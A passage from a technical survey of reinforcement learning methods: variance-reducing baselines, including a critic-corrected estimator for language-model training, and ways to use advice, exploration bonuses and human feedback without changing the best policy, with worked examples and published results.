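$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi - \bar A)\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

If $\phi$ is accurate, this bias is small and the variance falls by roughly a factor of $\kappa^2$, so the mistake can do more good than harm. It seems to have done so for Q-Prop. Over ten runs on the humanoid and a running robot, the published program beat TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. When Tucker and colleagues scaled both parts equally, the advantage disappeared. On a simple pole-balancing task, all three versions did about equally well.

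Liu and colleagues reported that their Stein control variates cut the variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a critic that had not trained long enough, and a state-only baseline achieved a similar reduction. Liu and colleagues' program also fitted the baseline to a batch of experience before using it on the same batch. This biases the gradient, which Schulman and colleagues avoid by updating the policy before fitting the baseline. The biased program performed best on the humanoid but was unstable on the running robot. Without the bias, the action-dependent and state-only baselines performed equally well.

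The third program, Grathwohl and colleagues' code for LAX, measured the variance of an estimator that neither of the compared methods used. It also gave LAX a different advantage estimator from the other method's. After correcting these errors, Tucker and colleagues found no improvement over a state-only baseline in continuous control.

They got a larger gain from a simpler change. Episodes in these benchmarks have a fixed maximum length, but the usual critic does not know how much time is left. They had the critic estimate an average future reward $\hat r(s)$ and an offset $\hat V'(s)$, and combined them as

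$$\hat V(s_t) = \hat r(s_t)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t} + \hat V'(s_t).$$

This beat the other baselines on three simulated robots, without adding bias.

These results come from tasks in which no single action matters much. Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to be more useful where one action can decide the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff, but did not test this. Later work has mostly accepted their conclusion. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), which proposes a new baseline for training language models, summarizes the evidence as showing that simple state-only baselines can match or beat more complicated ones when value estimates are good.

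### Actions with many parts

Some baselines can use information about actions without correction. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a baseline adds no bias if it is independent of the sampled action, so it can depend on more than the state. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) applied this to actions with several components, such as the forces at a robot's joints. If the policy chooses the components independently in each state, the baseline for one component can depend on all the others.

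Suppose an agent sets two switches independently, turning each on with probability one half, and receives a reward of 1 for each switch that is on. With a state-only baseline of 1, the update for the left switch is $+0.5$ when the two switches match and 0 when they differ. The average is correct, but the right switch adds noise. If the left switch's baseline is instead 0.5 plus the reward from the right switch, every update for the left switch is $+0.25$.

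In practice, Wu and colleagues learned one estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for all the components. To get the baseline for a component, they replaced only that component's sampled value with its mean. This worked about as well as averaging over many sampled values and took less computation.

The factorised baseline learned faster than a state-only one on three walking and running robots and on a five-fingered hand opening a door. Wu and colleagues also measured how the gain grew with the number of components, on a task where the agent had to match a fixed list of numbers. With 12 numbers, both baselines took 45.6 rounds of training on average. With 100, the factorised baseline took 136 rounds instead of 150, and with 2,000 it took 595.5 instead of 671.5. The reduction levelled off at about 11%, which is modest for a task designed to show the method's strengths.

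The baseline can also use information that the policy doesn't receive. In one test, a robot had to find a hole and insert a peg without being given the hole's location. It learned faster when the baseline received the location as an input. In another, two agents learned to reach their goals by communicating, and training was considerably faster when each agent's baseline included the other's state and action.

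Tucker and colleagues could not check this method because its code was not yet public, so their criticism of the other programs does not apply to it directly. But Wu and colleagues used simple baselines, linear in random features, so a better state-only critic might have achieved some of the same gain.

### Correcting a critic in language-model training

A language model's action is its next token, a word or part of a word, and its state is the text so far. Adding a token always produces the same new text, so all the noise after the prompt comes from the model's own choices. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, used this to remove noise from later actions as well as the current one. Let $\hat A$ now be a critic's estimate of each token's advantage, adjusted so that its average under the policy is zero in every state. Their estimate for the action at step 0 is

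$$\Big[G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(a_0 \mid s_0) + \sum_a \hat A(s_0,a)\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s_0).$$

The advantages of later tokens need no correction, because they average to zero whatever the model chose first. The bracket corrects the critic's errors on average. If the critic is exact, the bracket is zero and only the sum over possible next tokens remains, so the update is exact for each state. Pan and colleagues note that the method is algebraically the same as TrajCV, a control variate from 2020. Under their formulation, the critic should be trained to predict the whole return from the starting value and the advantages along the way.

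The sum over tokens resembles distillation, in which a teacher model scores every possible next token and a student model learns to match those scores. Distillation lacks the bracketed term that corrects the bias, so the student moves towards the teacher's scores even when they conflict with the task reward.

Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on 8.2 million existing answers to mathematics questions, then used it to train three smaller models. At the start of training, an ordinary value baseline reduced the variance by about 30%. Adding the advantages reduced it further for two of the models but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the critic made a few extreme errors. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

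| Model size | REINFORCE | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.5 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| 4 billion | 75.5 | 80.3 | 78.5 |

ABC took 100 updates and Dr. GRPO about 6,000, but each ABC update used roughly 30 times as many answers. In total, ABC generated about half as many new answers, not counting the 8.2 million used to train the critic. Pan and colleagues also found that, on all four benchmarks, the largest model solved fewer problems within 32 attempts with ABC than with Dr. GRPO. The comparison with REINFORCE does not separate the effect of the advantages from that of the ordinary value baseline.

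Another test compared ABC with training directly on the critic's advantages, which is biased because it omits the correction term. The biased version learned faster at first but then slowed down, while ABC continued to improve. Early on, a good critic's advantages were more useful than a noisy unbiased estimate, but their errors eventually limited the model's progress.

### Look-ahead and look-back advice

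Advice about actions can also enter the reward in a form that cancels over an episode. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed two ways to do this. Look-ahead advice uses the next action $a'$ as well as the next state:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s',a') - \phi(s,a).$$

If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from any step onwards add up to minus the potential of the action just taken, so

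$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \phi(s,a).$$

The recommended actions therefore lose the most value. In the one-decision example, good advice with $\phi(A) = 2$ and $\phi(B) = 0$ gives shaped values of $-1$ for A and 0 for B, so an agent that picks the higher shaped value chooses B. It must instead pick the action with the highest $Q' + \phi$, which restores the task values of 1 and 0. When values are stored in a table, $Q' + \phi$ changes exactly as an unshaped table would if it started at $\phi$ and had the same experiences, so the advice again acts as a first guess.

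Choosing the highest corrected value works only if the best policy always takes a definite action. If two states look identical to the agent but require different actions, the best policy may have to choose at random. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) therefore moves the correction into the policy gradient. Xiao and colleagues point out that look-ahead advice biases REINFORCE, and that adding $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ back to each return just recovers the original algorithm. The control variate avoids this by adding back the gradient of $\phi$'s average instead of the sampled value.

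Xiao and colleagues train a critic on the usual one-step error $\delta_t$, with the look-ahead reward $F$ added to the task reward, and train the policy on $\delta_t + \phi(s_t,a_t)$. An accurate critic cancels the next action's potential on average, which makes the gradient unbiased. Early in training the critic is inaccurate, so the agent gets credit for reaching a state where it then does what the adviser recommends. They prove that wherever training settles, the size of the true gradient is at most a constant times the critic's error. The proof assumes that the critic is linear in fixed features and learns faster than the policy.

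Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one:

$$F = \phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

In a task that never ends, the shaping rewards from step $t$ add up to $-\gamma^{-1}\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The agent cannot change its previous action, so this sum is a baseline and needs no correction. In a task that ends, the program must also subtract the last action's potential, or that potential stays in the agent's return. In the one-decision example, look-back advice without this subtraction is the same as adding $\phi$ as a reward.

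Xiao and colleagues tested both forms on a 10×10 grid with a puddle that the agent had to jump over. Each jump succeeded with probability 0.2, and two squares beside the goal looked the same to the agent. Look-back advice to move towards the goal cut the training needed from about 125 episodes to 25. Look-ahead advice helped at first, but the agent ended up needing about as many episodes as without advice.

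In the second test, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill had to build momentum by rocking back and forth. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the top and was penalized for the force it used, so it could learn to stay still. The action advice was to push in the direction the car was already moving, which a state-only potential cannot express. The state-only potential rose with the car's position, so it discouraged the car from backing up. Over ten runs, the car learned to reach the top in 10% without advice, 20% with the state-only potential, 40% with look-ahead advice and 100% with look-back advice.

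Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-back advice did better because it does not depend on an estimate of a future action. Bias may be another reason. Their proof shows that subtracting the previous action's potential is harmless, but something must also cancel the current action's potential, and their critic takes only the state as input. Suppose the one-decision task repeats forever in the same state, with the adviser who prefers B. The critic gives that state a single value, so it cannot subtract more after B than after A, and the average update is $-0.25$, as if $\phi$ were an ordinary reward. A critic that also took the previous state and action as input could cancel the potential exactly. The advice in the car task happened to be good, so rewarding the agent for following it would have helped.

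In 2022, Xiao and colleagues extended both forms to groups of agents. The potentials can depend on every agent's observations and actions. During training, each agent's critic can use all this information, but each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act separately afterwards. In three tasks with sparse rewards, the advised agents learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained on the task reward alone. They also did better than agents trained with a method that spreads the final reward evenly over the episode.

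## Using arbitrary advice and exploration bonuses without changing the best policy

Look-ahead and look-back advice both require a potential, but few advisers think in terms of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state and sets $\phi(s,a) = 1$ there and zero everywhere else. Without discounting, the look-ahead reward for taking that action is $0 - 1 = -1$, which penalizes the agent for following the advice. To prevent this, the expert would also have to raise the potentials of the state-action pairs that follow, which requires knowing where each action leads. It would be easier to specify the reward directly, as 1 for the encouraged action and 0 for the others.

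### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method accepts any such reward $e(s,a)$ from the expert and looks for a potential whose look-ahead reward matches it on average:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s',a')] - \phi(s,a) = e(s,a).$$

Rearranged, this is

$$\phi(s,a) = -e(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s',a')],$$

which is the equation for Q-values with $-e$ as the reward. The potential is therefore minus the total discounted advice reward that the agent can expect to collect from that point on. The agent can learn it in a second table, which it updates after every move alongside its ordinary Q-values but at a faster learning rate. At each step it receives the shaping reward $\gamma\,\phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \phi_t(s,a)$, where $\phi_t$ is the potential as it stands at time $t$.

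Look-ahead advice lowers the value of each action by its potential, so the agent normally has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that with a changing potential, the agent only has to add back the initial value $\phi_0$. By their argument, if the table of potentials starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the expert can use any reward with a guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

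They tested this on a 20×20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, where the expert rewarded every move right or down. An agent given this reward directly got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to go back and forth to collect the reward again. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice. The method also beat four alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

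### The wrong index

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof. From step $t$ onwards, the shaping rewards add up to $-\phi_t(s_t,a_t)$, the potential at the moment the agent acts. This equals $-\phi_0$ only for the first action of training. After that, the potential is no longer zero and differs between actions, so an agent that leaves it out ranks its actions wrongly.

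The same conclusion follows from the method's aim, which is to make the shaping reward match $e$ on average. If it does, then once the potential has settled, the agent is training on $r + e$, as if the trainer had added the advice to the task reward. In the earlier choice between action A, which returns 1, and action B, which returns 0, suppose an adviser gives a reward of 2 for B. The episode ends after the choice, so $\phi(B)$ settles at $-2$ and the shaping reward for B is $0 - (-2) = 2$. B is now worth 2 and A only 1.

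The original experiments had not revealed this because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent with the learned potential did not converge to the best policy, and more random exploration at the start did not help. The agent did converge when it added the current potential $\phi_t$ back before choosing an action.

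However, the corrected method slowed learning even when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal. The agent adds back the latest potential, while its Q-values reflect older ones. Suppose an adviser gives 1 for an action that ends the episode, the task reward is zero so far, and both tables start at zero with a learning rate of 0.2. After three tries, the potential is $-0.488$, but the shaped Q-value has risen only to 0.104. Their sum is $-0.384$, so the recommended action looks worse than one the agent has never tried. The sum returns to zero as the tables settle, but by then the advice no longer affects the choice. The correction stopped the advice from changing the best policy, but it also removed the faster learning that the original method could provide.

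### Letting the advice fade

Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone. In policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, the agent learns $Q(s,a)$ from the task reward only and learns the value of the advice, $W(s,a)$, separately. $W$ is the total discounted advice reward the agent expects to collect, or minus the potential above. When the agent is not exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest

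$$Q(s,a) + \xi\, W(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, so it reaches zero after $C$ episodes. From then on the agent learns as usual, keeping what it learned while following the advice. Policy invariance follows trivially, provided enough training and exploration remain.

Bad advice delays the outcome but doesn't change it. With the adviser who prefers B by 2, an agent that already knows the true values of A and B still chooses B until $\xi$ falls below one half. That takes about 25 episodes if $C = 50$ and about 3 if $C = 5$.

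In the 2×2 grid, PIES agents found the best policy even with the bad expert, and with the good one they learned slightly faster than unadvised agents. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned $C$ separately for each expert, and the best values were 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A trainer who can tune $C$ this way already knows whether to trust the adviser. Still, an agent with the bad expert and $C = 50$ also recovered soon after the advice had faded, so the choice of $C$ matters less than it might seem. PIES gave a clearer gain in the 20×20 grid ($C = 100$) and the pole-balancing task ($C = 200$), but the researchers tried only good advice there.

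### Advice that only chooses the data

PIES changes what the agent tries and leaves the task reward as it is. A policy-gradient agent can use advice in the same way, but REINFORCE needs a correction, because its formula averages over episodes played with the policy in training. Let $\pi$ be that policy and $\mu$ the guided policy that actually picks the actions. The agent multiplies the update from each episode by an importance weight,

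$$\rho = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat g = \rho \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t.$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so $\rho$ is how many times as likely the episode is under $\pi$ as under $\mu$. Weighting by $\rho$ turns an average over guided episodes into an average over unguided ones, so $\hat g$ is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient whatever the quality of the advice. This requires $\mu$ to sometimes take every action that $\pi$ might take, which rules out a guide that always enforces its advice.

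The earlier ten-step task shows how much this can help. The agent chooses correctly half the time at each step and earns a reward of 1 only if all ten choices are right. The table gives the results when a guide picks the actions.

| How often the guide is right | Successes | Weight of a success | Average update to the first logit | Episodes needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no guidance) | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 0.0005 | 102,300 |
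| 80% | 1 in 9.3 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 830 |
| 20% | 1 in 9.8 million | 9,537 | 0.0005 | 977 million |

The average update is the same in every row, but the agent needs about 120 times fewer episodes to measure it with a good guide, so it can use a much higher learning rate. The estimate is still unbiased with a bad guide, but in practice the agent sees only zeros.

The trouble with importance weights is that they multiply. Suppose $\pi$ chooses evenly between two actions and the guide prefers one of them 80% of the time. The average squared ratio for one step is

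$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.8} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.2} = 1.5625,$$

so if the guide does this at every step, the variance of the weight after $T$ steps is $1.5625^T - 1$. That is about 86 after 10 steps and 5 billion after 50. The ten-decision task escapes this problem because every guided choice matters to the outcome. If the guide also steered 50 choices that made no difference, their ratios would still enter the product and swamp the gain.

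The variance is lower when the guide's preference is weaker. If the guide picks one action 55% of the time, the variance after 50 steps is about 0.65. When weighting the reward at step $k$, the agent can also leave out the ratios for later actions, because that reward depends only on the actions up to step $k$. Capping the weights reduces the variance further but makes the estimate biased. One-step Q-learning needs no weights, because its update uses the best next action regardless of how the current one was chosen.

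### Bonuses that never run out

When no adviser is available, the agent can encourage itself to explore with an intrinsic reward, a bonus usually given for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest version is $\alpha/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. In large environments, the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so the bonus often comes from a neural network's prediction errors, which tend to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

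Such a bonus can attract the agent to things that are merely unpredictable. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a television showing random images into a simulated maze. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation stayed in front of the television, because practice never made the images predictable. This behavior is called the noisy-TV problem, and Forbes and colleagues mention that a programmer ran into a version of it while training an agent to play Pokémon.

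Random network distillation (RND) is less prone to it. The agent trains one network to predict the output of a fixed, randomly weighted network, and receives the prediction error as its bonus. Since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, the error shrinks as the observation becomes familiar. But RND agents tend to seek danger once they have used up the easy bonuses. Researchers call this behavior "dancing with skulls" in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

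Even a bonus that shrinks with every visit can change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey, a grid-world with a key, a door and a goal, using the bonus $\alpha/n(s)$ and restarting the count in each episode. If the agent is one step from the goal and has been on that square $n$ times, waiting for a step reduces its task return by $1-\gamma$ and adds a bonus of $\alpha/(n+1)$. The bonus exceeds the loss while $n$ is below 4 if $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, but it never does if $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

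A trainer could keep lowering $\alpha$ until the agent stops wasting time, but that also weakens exploration. Ordinary potential-based shaping doesn't apply directly, because these bonuses depend on the agent's past, not just its current state.

### Taking the bonus back later

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed letting the agent collect its bonuses as usual and then taking them all back on the last step. They call the method potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. In an episode of $N$ steps with bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots$, the last step carries the shaping reward

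$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}.$$

The division by powers of $\gamma$ makes each repayment as large, discounted back to the start, as the bonus it cancels. The total over the episode is then zero for every policy. From step $t$ onwards, what remains is

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{t-1} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,t-n}},$$

which is the agent's debt for the bonuses it has already collected. Its next action cannot change that debt, so the ranking of its actions stays the same. The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have more influence, does not.

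For plain REINFORCE, the amount still to be subtracted is a baseline, so the converted bonus does not encourage exploration. PBIM can help only an agent that has not yet learned to account for this subtraction, for example because its critic has not learned to predict it. Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the subtraction at the end of the episode to make it hard for the agent to learn that the bonuses have no net value.

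Because of the delay, bonuses that are always positive lead to a large penalty at the last step, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of the bonus at each step so that the final penalty averages about zero.

In their later study, they generalised PBIM to generalized reward matching, or GRM, which lets the trainer choose when the agent repays. Let $m_{t,i}$ be the fraction of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. Then

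$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \frac{F_i\, m_{t,i}}{\gamma^{\,t-i}}.$$

The repaid fractions of each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before its bonus. One tested version repays each bonus after a fixed delay of $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With $D = 0$ the agent repays at once and gets no bonus, and with a very long delay the method becomes PBIM. With $D = 1$ the agent receives $F_t - F_{t-1}/\gamma$ at each step, so it gains mainly when the bonus rises, as it does when the agent enters a new area.

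The table shows their DoorKey results with PPO, $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the setting in which the raw bonus distorts the task most. An episode could last up to 640 steps.

| Bonus | Training steps until convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Raw | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
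| GRM, $D = 10$, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, $D = 1$, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, $D = 1$, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but with the raw bonus it took about 25 more steps than necessary. All the converted bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, yet the agent learned nothing with one version of PBIM and, with the other, still took about 15 more steps than necessary per episode at the end of training. With the smaller bonus and $\gamma = 0.99$, every agent learned the task, slightly sooner with the raw bonus than with normalised PBIM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier settings the agent may learn, before it has finished exploring, that the bonus will be taken back. They report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which gives little idea of how much the results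 would vary between training runs.

They also tried RND on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the bonus was not needed. Over ten runs, the raw bonus and unnormalised PBIM stopped the agent from reaching the goal, while normalised PBIM did as well as training without a bonus. On a cliff 50 squares long, normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than training without a bonus, but the agent did not learn to cross reliably with any method.

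### Editing the bonus only where it misleads

Policy invariance does not require cancelling every bonus. A bonus can make a good action look even better without changing the best policy. *Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping*, or ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a preference based on the task reward. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced ADOPS in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* after finding that cancelling every bonus failed in longer games.

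The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let $V$ and $Q$ be the task values of the current state and action, and let $V_F$ be the expected future bonus. The program computes

$$\Omega = \big[V + V_F(s)\big] - \big[Q + F + \gamma V_F(s')\big],$$

the amount by which the action falls short of the policy's average when task reward and bonus count together. It then adds a correction to the bonus:

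$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min(0,\ \Omega - \varepsilon) & \text{if } Q < V, \\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q \ge V, \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. An action that is worse than average for the task must stay worse than average in total, and one that is at least average must stay so.

For example, suppose that in some state $V = 0.5$ and $V_F = 0.3$, so the average total is 0.8. Watching the television has a task value of 0.4 and brings 0.6 in bonuses, for a total of 1.0. ADOPS cuts the bonus by just over 0.2, which brings the total just below 0.8. Walking to the door has a task value of 0.7 and no bonus, so ADOPS adds 0.1 to raise the total to 0.8. If walking to the door also brought a bonus of 0.3, its total would be 1.0 and ADOPS would make no change.

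Unlike PBIM and GRM, this works for bonuses that depend on future actions and for tasks that never end. It also allows useful shaping that is not potential-based. A bonus that copies the task reward, for example, cannot change the best policy, but GRM would still cancel it.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that training never settles on a policy when a better action is available in some state. Here, "better" means that the new action is at least as good as the current one under the current policy, and strictly better under the policy that results from switching to it. Forbes and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for any algorithm that explores nearby policies, but policy-gradient methods can settle early on a poor action, as Williams showed for a learner with two actions.

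The second assumption is that the values are accurate. The main proof uses exact values, and the extension to learned critics assumes that their errors are bounded and training converges. If the task critic wrongly rates watching television above average, ADOPS preserves the bonus for watching it. This is most likely early in training on a sparse-reward task, when both task values are close to zero and small errors can change which case applies. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, which starts with the raw bonus and phases in the correction during training.

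### The test in *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a standard test of exploration because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents on it with RND bonuses and compared the final game scores.

| Method | Runs | Compared with the raw RND bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, either version | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM, $D = 1$, normalised | 10 | worse ($p = 0.009$) |
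| GRM, $D = 1$, not normalised | 10 | worse ($p = 0.031$) |
| PIES | 20 | worse, not significantly ($p = 0.059$) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher average, no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | better ($p = 0.038$) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | higher average, no significant difference reported |

PBIM failed because it divides by powers of $\gamma$. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 4,500-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step must carry a penalty of about $1/0.99^{4500}$, or more than $10^{19}$. In a DoorKey episode of 640 steps, the penalty would be about 620. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of the larger size in training. These penalties drove the agent's policy to a single action, standing still, and it never explored again. A shorter delay avoids such large penalties but leaves less time for the bonus to have an effect. In single trial runs,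 $D = 1$ did best.

PIES did well at first. Forbes and colleagues faded the bonus to zero by halfway through training, and scores dropped sharply as it approached zero and never recovered. Unlike the small grids, this game seems to need exploration bonuses for most of training. PIES cannot provide them for that long and still leave the agent time to unlearn their effects.

All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES by a wide margin, with $p$-values below 0.0001. Their advantage over the raw bonus is less certain. Only ADOPES was significantly better, and its $p$-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three variants against the same baseline. That baseline may also have been too weak. Forbes and colleagues used RND's default bonus weight and inferred from PIES's early success that a lower one would probably work better, so a well-tuned raw bonus might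 perform as well as ADOPES. The experiment also used only one game, which is limited evidence for a general method.

### Potentials that measure what the agent has learned

PBIM and GRM make the agent repay its bonuses by the end of each episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that this makes no sense for a bonus that measures information, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. They treat the agent's whole training history $h_t$ as part of its state, an approach known as Bayes-adaptive because the agent's beliefs about its environment change with experience. A potential can then depend on everything the agent has seen:

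$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

For example, $\phi$ could be the number of different squares the agent has visited since training began. This count rises with each new square and never falls.

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of the agent's situation into the value of the information it has gathered and the value of its current position given only what it knew at the start. A good bonus tracks one or both. A bonus for surprise tracks neither when the agent watches the noisy television, which produces surprising observations but no information that helps the agent earn more reward.

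Their strongest theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning agent and scores it by the reward it collects while it learns. Shaping preserves the best learning agents in every meta-learning problem if and only if it has the form above. In one test, each learner got 10 pulls on a slot machine with two arms, which paid with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. To discourage needless switching, the shaping counted the pulls on whichever arm had paid first. Using this count directly as a reward produced learners that stuck with the first arm that paid, even when it was the bad one. Using it as a potential sped up the training and still led to the best strategy.

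In ordinary reinforcement learning, the guarantee is weaker and needs a potential that has an upper limit and never decreases. When the shaping rewards in an episode are added up, the potential at its end remains, and a policy that makes new discoveries can raise it. But because the potential never decreases, one between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.1 at most ten times. After some point in training, the remaining rises are too small to change the best policy by more than a chosen margin, though nobody can predict when that point will come. If episodes can end at different times, a nonzero final potential can still reward the agent for finishing earlier or later, as in ordinary shaping.

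Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea on the car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a task reward of $-1$ per step. They trained PPO ten times with each kind of shaping. When the agent was rewarded for distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as a state potential preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its gains whenever it rolled down. The car learned to reach the goal sooner when the shaping used the greatest distance it had reached at any time in training, smoothed so that one lucky swing did not count in full. With this shaping, rolling back brought no extra penalty.

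For the noisy television problem, they suggest splitting the usual prediction-error bonus into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error on the current state, and the second is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The first cancels over an episode like any other potential, and watching random images cannot keep raising the second. The trainer can replace the fixed model and examples between batches, but not during an episode. Converting a bonus this way takes some thought, whereas PBIM and GRM accept most existing bonuses unchanged.

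### Requiring the agent to do no worse on the task

A trainer can also leave the bonus in place and limit how much task return the agent may give up for it. The problem is then to maximise $J + J_F$ subject to

$$J \ge J_{\text{ref}},$$

where $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the task return of some reference policy. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a weight $\eta \ge 0$ and train the agent on

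$$(1+\eta)\,r + F.$$

The program raises $\eta$ while the agent falls short of the reference and lowers it when the agent does better. In the three-square corridor, a one-sided bonus of 0.3 reversed the gradient at the middle square. Increasing the weight of the task reward corrects the gradient's direction once $0.171\,(1+\eta) > 0.81 \times 0.3$, which requires $\eta$ above about 0.42. The trainer doesn't need to calculate this threshold, because $\eta$ keeps rising as long as the agent falls short of the reference.

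EIPO, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes this approach to exploration bonuses. It trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the reference. In effect, it reduces the bonus when exploration no longer helps and increases it when the agent needs it. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO does not guarantee that the set of best policies stays the same, and that it requires extra networks and computation.

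The constraint guarantees a best policy only if $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the best possible task return. A reference policy trained only on a sparse task reward may never find that reward. $J_{\text{ref}}$ is then zero, and an agent that watches television all day meets the constraint. The reference could instead be a policy trained on the bonus alone, which would force the agent to do at least as well on the task as pure exploration does. In either case, the constraint guarantees only the task return that the reference policy has already achieved.

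## What human feedback means, and when its influence should remain

A person's rating is harder to interpret than an exploration bonus, which a program computes from an exact definition. Someone who watches an agent and presses a button for "good" may mean that the step was valuable in itself, that it will lead to reward later, that it was better than the agent's usual behaviour, or that it was the right move. Each meaning calls for a different update, and an agent that assumes the wrong meaning can learn bad behaviour from sensible feedback.

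### Four readings of "good"

Suppose the agent in the three-square corridor always moves from S to M, then moves to G or back to S with equal probability. The discount is 0.9, and reaching G gives a reward of 1. The table shows how a perfectly informed trainer would rate each move under each reading.

| Meaning of the rating | S to M | M to G | M back to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for this step | 0 | 1 | 0 |
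| Long-run value under the best policy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Advantage over current behaviour | 0 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Vote for the right action | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If human feedback is a reward for the current step, the agent has to add up the later rewards as well, as REINFORCE does. If it rates an action's long-run value, it already includes the future, and the agent should just choose the action with the highest rating. If it is an advantage, the agent can use it in place of the return in a policy gradient. If it is a vote, the agent can treat it as evidence about which action is right.

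An agent that adds up long-run values as if they were rewards gets 1.8 for going straight to G and about 8.6 for shuttling between S and M forever. Adding up votes also makes shuttling score higher, at 5.3 compared with 1.9 for going straight. If the agent instead treats step rewards as long-run values, every move except the last appears to have no value, and in a longer corridor the agent gets no guidance until it is next to the goal.

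Adding up advantages is harmless on average, because the later ones average zero under the current policy. But advantages go out of date as soon as the policy changes.

### TAMER and the trouble with praise

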